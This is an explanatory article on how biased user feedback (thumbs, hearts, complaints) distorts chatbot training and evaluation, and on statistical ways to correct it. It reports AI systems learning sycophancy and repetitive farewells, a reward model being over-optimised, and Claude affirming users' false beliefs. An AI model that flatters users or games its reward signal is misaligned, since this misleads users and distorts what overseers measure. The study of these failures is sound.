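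Two changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the thumbs signal gets a quarter of the total weight, the candid reply still leads by 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2, or 0.25 points. Now suppose a second change halves the main signal's preference for candour. That change alone would leave the candid reply 0.5 points ahead, but with both changes it trails by 0.125 points.

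Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users, and the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions and later said this was the wrong decision.

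OpenAI used thumbs ratings in training and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. A test that relies on the same kind of rating can't show that the ratings reward the wrong thing. The tests also measured side-by-side choices and usage patterns, and usage data includes people who never rate anything. But OpenAI doesn't say which measures favoured the update.

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed, because the company published no results for the same update without it. OpenAI also didn't compare users who rate with users who don't, or report when in a conversation people press the buttons. It says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. This could be because most ratings come from a minority who like flattery, or because most users enjoy flattery when they receive it. A more representative sample of users would help in the first case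 but would have produced much the same model in the second.

OpenAI has since said it will block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional test phase for users who want to give direct feedback, who would be another self-selected group.

### Training on "love" reactions

Meta ran a more informative experiment, because it varied only how much weight training gave to user feedback. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that hearts were concentrated in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

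The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, counting a heart as positive and no heart as negative. They raised the share of hearts in the data to 10%. That adds roughly the same amount to the log-odds of a heart for every reply, so it shouldn't change how the model ranks replies. Counting silence as a negative verdict matters more. If only pleased users add hearts, the reward model learns

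P(heart) = P(user is pleased) × P(user adds a heart, if pleased)

and can't separate the two factors. Suppose a repaired spreadsheet formula pleases 90% of users and one in 1,000 of those adds a heart. A friendly farewell pleases 60%, and two in 1,000 of those add one. The farewell then earns hearts 0.12% of the time and the repair 0.09%, so the reward model ranks the farewell higher.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, varying the weight on predicted hearts while keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. They then randomly assigned users to a version, with at least a million prompts for each.

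| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" | Average helpfulness score | Violations in safety tests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The interval for the larger gain is 19% to 37%.

The paper reports the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only the differences between scores are meaningful. A drop of 0.25 points implies that annotators would prefer the original model's reply about 56% of the time in a typical comparison. This loss is modest, but it came from training on a signal that the company had chosen as a sign of satisfaction.

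Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply when the user's messages were unclear. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. At that rate, the extra goodbyes would explain only about two percentage points of the 28% increase. A warmer tone probably explains more, since the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

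Shorter conversations could also have raised the figure, because Han and colleagues measured hearts per prompt. If conversations shrank from ten prompts to eight and users gave as many hearts per conversation as before, the rate would rise by 25%. The paper doesn't report how long conversations were in each group.

The model's goodbyes are good evidence of bias in when people respond. Users gave hearts at the end of conversations, and the model learned to end conversations. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about who responds. Random assignment makes the three groups of users comparable, but within each group, the people who add hearts may still differ from those who don't.

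User feedback also showed signs of bias. Users rarely add hearts to refusals, so the reward model gave even justified refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter this. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

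Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that training for hearts brings people back, because enthusiastic users may both react more and return more. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the share of replies that got a heart. The reward model can therefore predict hearts very well, but a heart doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot helped.

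### CharacterFlywheel

Meta was more cautious in CharacterFlywheel, its programme for improving the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who chose between replies. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict five reactions from users and kept two, one for a thumbs-up and one for whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

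In a small study, both largely agreed with the reward model built on annotators' choices. But the team found four biases that made predictions of user reactions unsuitable as a direct reward.

| What users did | What a model can learn from it | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored early clarifying questions and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer | To write a long answer instead of asking what the user means | When people respond |
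| Gave a thumbs-up at the end, amid thanks and good wishes | To flatter | When people respond |
| Gave different ratios of thumbs up to thumbs down in different tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation | To recognise the task and ignore the quality of the reply | Who responds, or what they reward |
| Let their mood from earlier turns affect the rating | To detect the mood and ignore the latest reply | What people reward |

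The differences between tasks could have two causes. Users may be happier with romantic role-play than with generated images, or satisfied users may be more likely to press the button in one task than the other. Nie and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations. They connect the thumbs-up at farewells with the sycophancy in ChatGPT, although OpenAI didn't mention farewells in its account of the GPT-4o update.

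If a system compares two replies to the same message, the task and the user's earlier mood are the same for both, so any bonus they add to the scores cancels out. The bonus does harm when the system compares scores from different conversations, and it could also do harm if a reply can change the task, for example by turning a request for advice into a flirtation.

#### The failure of version 12

Meta released eight versions between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, and tested each for a week against the model then in use. It measured how regularly people used the product (breadth) and how much active users used it (depth). Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and lowered depth by 2.9%.

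The scores from Meta's reward models had shown signs of a problem. A reward model trained on conversations from the public scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, when 50% to 65% was normal for successful versions. Another reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the first reward model scored unreliably. Emoji use also rose sharply in versions 11 and 12.

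This failure is weaker evidence against thumbs data than it may seem, because annotators in Meta's process label conversations from both sources, and the paper doesn't say that predicted thumbs directly rewarded version 12. The failure shows that a reward model can be wrong outside the conversations it learned from, and that a second reward model trained on different conversations can expose the error. It doesn't show whether the users who give thumbs feedback are unusual.

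Meta nevertheless cited version 12, along with the four biases, as a reason to restrict its use of user reactions. It now uses the predictions only as extra scores in rejection sampling, in which a model writes several replies to a prompt and the system keeps the best one as a training example if it scores high enough. This method optimizes less strongly for a flawed score, because the system can only pick from replies that its models already write. Meta also tries to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%.

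The next three versions did better, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. But depth averages only over people who used the product that week, so it would rise if the least interested users left. Neither breadth nor depth measures whether the conversations helped people.

#### Which prompts to train on

Nie and colleagues also had to choose which user prompts to train on. A common method is to pick the prompts whose replies score lowest on average, assuming these are the hardest. When the team did this, role-play and romance appeared four times as often as they should have. Longer conversations tended to get lower scores regardless of difficulty.

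Because only differences between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry model, training on choices doesn't prevent every reply to a prompt *x* from gaining the same constant *c(x)*, which can vary between prompts. The constant shifts the average score for a prompt but has no effect on the variance:

average of (r + c(x)) = average of r + c(x)

variance of (r + c(x)) = variance of r

Suppose three replies to an email request score 2.5, 2 and 1.5, while three replies in a long role-play score −0.5, −1 and −1.5. A rule based on low averages picks the role-play, because its average is −1 and the email's is 2. Both sets of scores have the same variance, so a rule based on variance ranks them equally.

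Meta switched to choosing prompts with high variance, which it considers a better sign of difficulty. This avoids the arbitrary constant but misses prompts to which every reply is equally bad. The paper's description of training still lists low scores as a reason for choosing prompts, so it is unclear how completely the new rule replaced the old one.

The fourfold skew came from Meta's own selection rule, which favoured romantic conversations, and had nothing to do with who rated or when. Even if users had answered every request honestly, Meta would still have trained too much on romance.

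Prompts can also become outdated. In another A/B test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest model increased depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% compared with training on prompts from conversations with earlier versions.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

The clearest evidence that people sometimes reward the wrong thing comes from a study that measured ratings without training a model on them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that had "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs or that the user was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy and writing every message a user sends in a romance.

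Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. To study how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model classified both samples.

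Rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. This was true of all three forms of disempowerment and consistent across subjects. But the share fell below average when users seemed to have actually acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. Such users had often expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had drafted. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave favourable ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

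Part of the problem is therefore the timing of the feedback. A user who rates a draft before sending it can't yet know how the recipient will react. Asking later might reveal some regret, but it wouldn't help users who never discover they were misled.

Which users rate their conversations is harder to assess. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that these users may not represent all Claude users, and that the sample probably overrepresents conversations at both extremes. If people who feel uneasy after a very personal conversation tend to leave without rating it, such conversations would look more popular than they are.

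The study also can't show that users liked the disempowering content itself. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. These conversations may also have been warmer or longer than others. The data do support Sharma and colleagues' more limited argument that ratings should have been lower if users noticed disempowerment and disliked it.

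Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, but a change in who rates could explain some of the increase. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 600 complaints about simple failures and 30 disempowering conversations. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 30 conversations make up 4.3% of the ratings instead of 3%. Sharma and colleagues list this as one of several explanations they can't separate.

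They also tested whether a reward model would reproduce the preference seen in the ratings. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and picked the replies scored highest by a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This selection did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. The reward model was therefore less biased towards such replies than the raw ratings suggest, but it didn't discourage them either.

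### Learning from conversations without asking

Companies and researchers can also look for feedback in what users type next. A user who types "That's not what I meant" is complaining without being asked. Collecting feedback this way doesn't interrupt people, but it is still subject to selection bias, because some dissatisfied users complain, some rephrase their request and others leave.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build training data from user feedback. It used GPT-4 to search about 149,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. When a user was dissatisfied, GPT-4 summarised what that user seemed to want and wrote a new reply to match. This produced 20,281 training pairs, each with the new reply as the preferred one and the reply that had caused the complaint as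 the rejected one.

Training on the pairs improved several small models. Phi 3's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. Most of that gain probably came from GPT-4's writing, because Phi 3 reached 32.5% after training on GPT-4's replies to UltraFeedback prompts, which involved no user complaints. Qwen 2 did slightly better with the UltraFeedback prompts than with the complaints (40.6% against 39.4%).

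The collection leans towards unhappy users. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. Shi and colleagues say that users are twice as likely to give written feedback when dissatisfied, and warn that the data may represent only a minority of users. The true ratio could be much higher, because it depends on how many users were satisfied overall. If users were satisfied in 82% of conversations, as with the invented assistant, these counts would mean that dissatisfied users were about 11 times as likely to comment.

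Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested the idea more strictly in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena. When they labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand, they found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages from users, and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In the earlier study, GPT-4 had found feedback in only about 13% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. The two studies used different samples, and Liu and colleagues also counted rephrased requests and requests for more information as feedback. The definition of feedback thus acts much like a trigger, because it determines which conversations supply the training data.

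Automatic detection adds errors. In the hand-labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Praise was a particularly poor guide to quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused, and in LMSYS some used praise to encourage it to go further. Collecting more praise wouldn't solve this, because these users were rewarding behaviour that an operator would want to prevent. Requests that led to praise were also lower in quality than random ones, on average, in LMSYS but slightly higher in WildChat, so praise can mean different things in products with different users.

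#### Where complaints helped

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to a complaint, either with or without seeing the complaint. As a control, GPT-4o-mini also answered randomly chosen requests. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of each kind. They compared this training with a simpler method that makes praised replies more likely and replies that drew complaints less likely.

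The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as simple signals | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
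| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written to address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of users' complaints improved results on MT-Bench but worsened them on WildBench. With LMSYS data, it again worsened both models' results on WildBench, and it improved only Vicuna's on MT-Bench. Using complaints only to choose which requests to train on was not reliably better than choosing at random. Much of the improvement came from having a stronger model write the answers, which requires no user feedback.

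Some of the detected complaints weren't complaints, which probably made the comparison less clear, but those errors don't explain why addressing complaints made the models worse on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are clearer, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes when it should follow the instructions. If someone asks for a chart and then complains that the vertical axis has no label, the new training example pairs the original request, which didn't mention a label, with a chart that has one. That suits many people who ask for charts. But if the complaint was that an explanation was too long, the model learns to give shorter explanations to other users, who may want the detail.

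## Can the bias be detected and corrected?

An operator can correct the bias that comes from choosing when to ask if it records the probability of asking at each moment. The bias that comes from users deciding whether to answer is harder to correct, because the correction requires information that the answers don't contain. Some tests can reveal this bias, but it may still be present when they find nothing.

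### What the system should record

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on systems that learn by trying different actions, lists what to log for every decision: the context, the chosen action, the outcome and the probability of choosing that action. For feedback requests, the action is to ask or not to ask, and the outcome is the user's reply. The system should log the probability when it decides, because later software changes can make the probability impossible to reconstruct.

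The textbook warns that logs are often wrong, for instance because another rule has overridden the original decision. Suppose a trigger selects 8% of hard conversations, but a limit on interruptions blocks half of the requests to heavy users, so their true asking probability is 4%. If the log still shows 8%, an analyst will give their answers half the weight they should have. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that handles choosing, logging, learning and deployment together, partly to prevent incorrect data collection.

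The log should also include the trigger value, which is the uncertainty score or detector output used to decide whether to ask. An analyst can use it to check the asking probabilities and to see how satisfaction varies with the trigger value. The log should include the model version too, because a new version can change both how satisfied users are and which conversations set off the trigger.

For each request, the system should record whether the user saw it, skipped it or answered it. Someone who closed the window before the pop-up appeared never decided whether to answer, and may have different opinions from someone who dismissed it. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) recommends keeping every request and response over time, including the requests to people who never answered.

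Operators also need basic data on conversations where the system didn't ask for feedback, or they can't tell how the sample differs from conversations overall. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) describes an in-product survey that sampled people active in a given month, although the researchers wanted to study everyone active over six months. Frequent users were therefore more likely to be sampled.

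### Weighting by the asking probability

Suppose the invented assistant asks for feedback in 8% of hard conversations and 0.5% of routine ones, which comes to 2,000 requests a week. Suppose also, for now, that everyone answers.

| Kind of conversation | Requests | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Weight of each answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 400 | 360 | 40 | 200 |
| Hard | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 12.5 |

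The raw result is 1,160 satisfied users out of 2,000, or 58%. Inverse-probability weighting counts each answer 1/*a* times, where *a* is its asking probability:

weighted satisfaction = sum of (y / a) / sum of (1 / a)

Both sums run over the answers, and *y* is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one. Each routine answer represents 200 conversations and each hard one represents 12.5. The 360 routine and 800 hard answers from satisfied users therefore represent 360 × 200 + 800 × 12.5 = 82,000 of the 100,000 conversations, which gives the true figure of 82%.

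The cost is lost precision, because a few answers now carry most of the weight. Statisticians often express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of (weights²)

Here it is 100,000² / 16,250,000, or about 615. The operator sent 2,000 requests and got the precision of 615.

A minimum asking rate keeps the weights from growing too large. If the operator cut the rate for routine conversations to 0.05% and moved the spare requests to hard ones, only 40 answers, each with a weight of 2,000, would represent 80,000 conversations. The margin of error would grow from about 2.4 percentage points to about 7.5. If the rate fell to zero, weighting could not correct the bias, because there would be no routine answers to weight.

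*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) used a simulation to find the best mix of uncertainty-based and uniform random sampling. The median best mix was 25% uncertainty-based and 75% uniform. The paper's own method, OPAL, showed no systematic need for such mixing, so the figure applies to uncertainty-based sampling and not to every design with unequal sampling probabilities.

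Weighting by the asking probability corrects for when the operator asks, but not for which users reply. If 10% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied ones answer, the operator gets 36 positive and 8 negative routine answers, and 80 positive and 160 negative hard ones. The raw share of positive answers is 41%. The weighted share is 8,200 / 11,800, or 69.5%, the same as random asking gave with these response rates. The weighted estimate is also less precise than under random asking, because the 284 answers have an effective sample size of about 77.

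### Post-stratification by topic

Post-stratification uses the known size of each group instead of the asking probabilities. The analyst averages the answers within each group and weights each average by the group's share of traffic. If everyone who is asked answers, this gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, as before.

Post-stratification also makes better use of the answers. The effective sample size of 615 assumes that the weights are unrelated to people's answers. But routine users mostly agree with one another, so 400 of them are enough for a fairly precise average. As a result, the post-stratified estimate is about as precise as a plain average of 980 answers collected by asking at random.

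With the unequal response rates, post-stratification does slightly better than weighting for asking alone. The routine answers are 82% positive and the hard ones 33% positive, so the combined estimate is 72% instead of 69.5%. The estimate improves because post-stratification corrects for the higher response rate in hard conversations, which is 15% against 11% in routine ones. The remaining ten-point error arises because dissatisfied users in each group are twice as likely to answer as satisfied ones. Dividing conversations into finer topics would help only if satisfied and dissatisfied users replied at more similar rates within each topic.

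### Spending requests where predictions are poor

Operators can get more out of each answer by combining it with a model's predictions of satisfaction. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes an estimator that starts from a prediction for every conversation and corrects it wherever somebody answered:

estimate = average over all conversations of [prediction + asked × (answer − prediction) / a]

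Here *asked* is 1 if the system asked and 0 if it didn't. If the model predicts a 90% chance of satisfaction for every routine conversation and the system asks in 0.5% of them, a satisfied answer contributes 0.9 + 0.1 × 200, or 20.9, and a dissatisfied one contributes 0.9 − 0.9 × 200, or −179.1. These contributions balance out on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad. But bad predictions and small asking probabilities make the estimate very noisy.

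*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives the rule for choosing *a* that minimises this noise. The probability of asking should be proportional to the typical prediction error, measured as the square root of the average squared error. For the invented assistant, the typical error is 0.3 in routine conversations and 0.5 in hard ones, if the model correctly predicts satisfaction rates of 90% and 50%. To measure satisfaction, the operator should therefore ask about 1.7 times as often in hard conversations as in routine ones. The design above asks 16 times as often, which makes sense only if finding failures is worth the lost precision.

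In this example, even the ideal ratio improves precision only as much as adding about 5% more evenly spread requests. An operator who only wants a satisfaction figure therefore loses almost nothing by asking at random.

Asking for feedback where a model is uncertain can also backfire. Li and colleagues used Pew survey data to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate, with a model deliberately trained on little data. The model's uncertainty scores were poor, so some people it was wrong about had very little chance of being sampled, and the resulting estimate was less precise than one from uniform sampling. The confidence intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should, so the poor scores did not bias the estimate.

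Their remedy is to blend the two rules:

a = (1 − ρ) × uncertainty-based probability + ρ × uniform probability

The system chooses ρ, between 0 and 1, to minimise the estimated noise, allowing for errors in that estimate. In the Pew example, the blend did better than both pure rules. With enough data, it is theoretically guaranteed to do no worse than either, provided the system can estimate the best ρ accurately and everyone selected answers. Not all chatbot users answer when asked.

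### Why the correction may not improve a trained model

Weighting can also correct the data a model learns from. An important case is active learning from a fixed pool, where a system picks examples one at a time and never picks the same one twice. Simple inverse-probability weights don't work there, because each choice changes the probabilities for the next one. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights that do:

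weight of pick m = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

*N* is the size of the pool, *M* is the number of examples the system will pick in total, and *q* is the probability it gave this example just before picking it. If every remaining example was equally likely to be picked, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. In a pool of 1,000 with 100 picks, a first pick that was five times as likely as average gets a weight of 0.28, and one that was a fifth as likely as average gets 4.6. If the system labels the whole pool, every weight is 1.

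The proof requires every remaining example to have some chance of being selected. Rules that always pick the top-scoring example break this condition, but having the system pick at random with a small probability restores it. This is the same safeguard as a minimum asking rate.

When Farquhar and colleagues used the weights to measure a model's error, the results matched the theory. Without weights, the estimated error was too high because active learning selects hard examples. The weights also helped when the researchers fitted a straight line to curved data. The unweighted line was skewed towards the unusual points that the system had picked, while the weighted line came close to the best line for the whole pool.

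With neural networks, however, the weighted versions did no better than the unweighted ones, and often did slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues trained networks with about 80,000 parameters to classify images of handwritten digits and clothing, and they attribute the result to overfitting. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error understates its error on new ones. Actively chosen examples are harder than average, which raises the training error. The two biases partly cancel, so removing only one can make the network perform worse.

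In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021), Murray, Allingham and colleagues tested whether overfitting had been hiding the benefit of the weights. They used networks that can favour fewer layers when data are scarce, and so overfit less. If overfitting had been the problem, the weights should have improved these networks' performance. On nine standard datasets, with 40 repetitions each, the weights again removed the bias from the measured error, but performance on new data stayed about the same.

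Murray and colleagues suggest that the random variation the weights add offsets the bias they remove. They regard overfitting as a kind of random variation, so in their view it can't cancel a bias. The test is less decisive than it sounds, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the selection bias was larger or smaller than the overfitting. Under both explanations, correctly weighting the training data is not enough reason to expect a flexible model to behave better.

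This fits the earlier result that the comparison distribution doesn't change what a sufficiently flexible reward model learns from unlimited data. For such a model, weights can only add noise. A reward model that can't tell hard conversations from routine ones is more like the straight line. In the example where hard conversations make up 80% of the data, weighting would bring the learned share of users who prefer long answers from 70% back to the true 40%. Neither study trained a reward model for a language model, so we don't yet know where large reward models fall between these cases.

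Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights more confidently for evaluation, where overfitting is not a concern, than for training. An operator could reasonably apply the weights to its satisfaction dashboard but not to its training data.

### Correcting thumbs ratings

Volunteered ratings have no asking probability to divide by. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, a 2026 paper by two researchers at Cisco, tries to estimate the missing probabilities. Software first groups conversations by topic. For each topic, a statistical model then considers three unknowns: the true share of satisfied users *q*, the share of satisfied users who rate *r₊*, and the share of dissatisfied users who rate *r₋*. The operator observes only two quantities:

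share of conversations with a thumbs up = q × r₊

share of conversations with a thumbs down = (1 − q) × r₋

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. The invented assistant's 820 thumbs up and 720 thumbs down fit all of the following cases equally well.

| True satisfaction | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 53% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 82% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

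The model therefore needs outside knowledge about how people use the buttons. The Cisco researchers supply it as two loose assumptions, called priors. The first is that about 7% of satisfied users rate, and the model treats values from roughly 4% to 11% as quite plausible. The second is that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.4 to 4.6 times. The model makes no such assumption about satisfaction itself, but it does assume that ratings are honest and that, within a topic, only satisfaction affects who rates.

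#### The simulation

The researchers tested the model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every response. They counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as a satisfied user. They started with 20,000 responses and dropped nearly half because the software couldn't assign those prompts to a topic. The rest fell into 18 topics. The researchers then hid most of the scores to simulate users whose likelihood of leaving a rating depended on the topic and on whether they were satisfied. The true satisfaction rate, including the hidden scores, was 62.5%.

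The table shows how far three estimates were from it, in percentage points. The first column gives the simulation's upper limit, in any topic, on the ratio of dissatisfied users' rating rate to satisfied users' rating rate.

| Highest ratio | Raw mean | Weighted by topic | Model with outside knowledge |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
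| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives errors of 4 to 13 points for the model and 25 to 43 for the raw mean. The detailed results put the raw mean's smallest error at 2.5 points, so the 25 looks like 2.5 with the decimal point misplaced. The correction helps when the bias is strong. When satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often, it makes the estimate worse, because the model assumes a difference in how often they rate.

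Weighting by topic left an error of about 25 points at a ratio of 10, for the same reason that post-stratification stopped at 72% in the invented example. Without informative priors, more elaborate versions of the model missed by 22 to 33 points at the same ratio. With those priors, the model's 95% interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but the typical interval was about 40 points wide, too wide for an operator to tell whether a new release had raised satisfaction by three points.

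Testing how well each version predicts further ratings doesn't show which one is right. A version that assumed equal rating rates within each topic misestimated true satisfaction by 26 points, yet predicted held-out feedback almost as well as the version with priors.

#### Where the outside knowledge comes from

The simulation gave the model favourable conditions because the prior was centred on the true average rating rate among satisfied users, which a real operator doesn't know. The simulation drew these users' rates evenly from 2% to 12%, for an average of 7%.

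The researchers suggest using dashboard counts to centre the priors. The operator doubles the observed thumbs-up rate to estimate *r₊* and divides thumbs down by thumbs up to estimate the ratio. Both shortcuts assume that half of all users are satisfied, so putting the two values back into the equations gives 50% satisfaction whatever the product's ratings. For the invented assistant, the shortcut gives a ratio of 0.88 when the true one is 4. The researchers argue that the priors are wide enough to absorb such errors, but a ratio of 4 would be about two and a half standard deviations from a prior centred on 0.88. Their simulation covered only one level of true satisfaction, which was fairly close to 50%.

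The paper also cites a deployed product whose raw feedback suggested 34% quality when the "recovered" quality was 83%. The figures come from the company's own earlier filing, Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, which describes the correction method. By the odds formula, dissatisfied users would have been about nine and a half times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. That is possible, but "recovered" suggests that the 83% came from a correction and not from asking the users who hadn't rated, so it is weak evidence that the method works.

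A better source of outside knowledge would be a small set of conversations with known quality, which the paper recommends as a check. If the operator learned from such a set that dissatisfied users of the invented assistant are four times as likely as satisfied ones to give a rating, the odds formula would correct the 53% to 82% without further modelling.

### Comparing early and late answers

*Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys* lists three checks that survey researchers routinely use: comparing respondents with nonrespondents on facts known about both, comparing early respondents with late ones, and comparing the results with an independent source. It cautions that differences in the first two checks don't prove that bias remains after weighting. A match on a fact used in the weighting doesn't prove that the bias is gone either, since the weights force that match. An operator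 who weights by topic should therefore check something else, such as conversation length.

*Issues Facing the Field* (Groves, Brick and colleagues, 2008) discusses replacements for the response rate as a measure of quality, including how much response rates vary between subgroups. For the invented assistant, the difference between an 11% response rate in routine conversations and 15% in hard ones would be a warning sign. But such measures don't show whether users' likelihood of responding is related to the answers they would give.

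Comparing early and late answers assumes that people who reply only after a reminder resemble people who never reply. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) analysed a postal survey about the 2020 US presidential election, sent to 8,000 addresses. Among people who replied to the first invitation, 87.9% had voted, compared with 81.9% of those who replied to the second. Official turnout was 66.4%, which implies that only 42.4% of nonrespondents voted. Late repliers were therefore closer to nonrespondents than early repliers were, but still much more likely to have voted.

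The decline from the first group to the second correctly indicated a bias. But treating nonrespondents like late respondents would still have produced an estimate above 80%, because the last people to answer were much more like the first than like the people who never answered.

The signal can be even weaker at the low response rates typical of software. Suppose the invented assistant sends a second request to the 1,764 users who ignored the first random one, and again 10% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users reply. The second round yields 148 positive and 58 negative answers, or 72% satisfied, compared with 69.5% in the first. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so an analyst would see no difference, even though the first estimate is 12.5 points too low.

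Li and colleagues go further and use the two rounds to correct the estimate. They assume that voting had the same effect on the odds of responding in both rounds, and add census data on age, sex and other characteristics. Their estimates came very close to official turnout. Nobody can test the assumption using the survey alone, and they note that it could fail if some people always answer the first request.

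A simplified version of the method assumes that satisfied users are equally likely to answer in each round. Positive answers fall by 10%, from 164 to 147.6 (the expected value), which implies that 10% of satisfied users answer each time and that there were 1,640 to begin with. Negative answers fall by 20%, from 72 to 57.6, which implies a 20% response rate and 360 dissatisfied users. The resulting estimate is that 82% of users are satisfied. But the method depends on small differences between counts. Ten more positive answers in the second round would imply more than 4,000 satisfied users among the 2,000 people asked.

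Harris and colleagues offer a related correction that uses the number of requests a person has received as a source of variation in who responds. It requires that a person's answer doesn't change over time or because of a reminder, and that people who reply late answer as accurately as those who reply early. These conditions are hard to meet with a chatbot, because users may change their minds about the chatbot's response before the reminder arrives.

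### Randomly encouraging people to answer

A more direct test is to give randomly chosen users a stronger reason to reply, then compare their answers with those of other users. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so their answers should also be alike if willingness to answer is unrelated to satisfaction. A difference that chance can't explain reveals nonresponse bias, as long as the encouragement doesn't change what people say.

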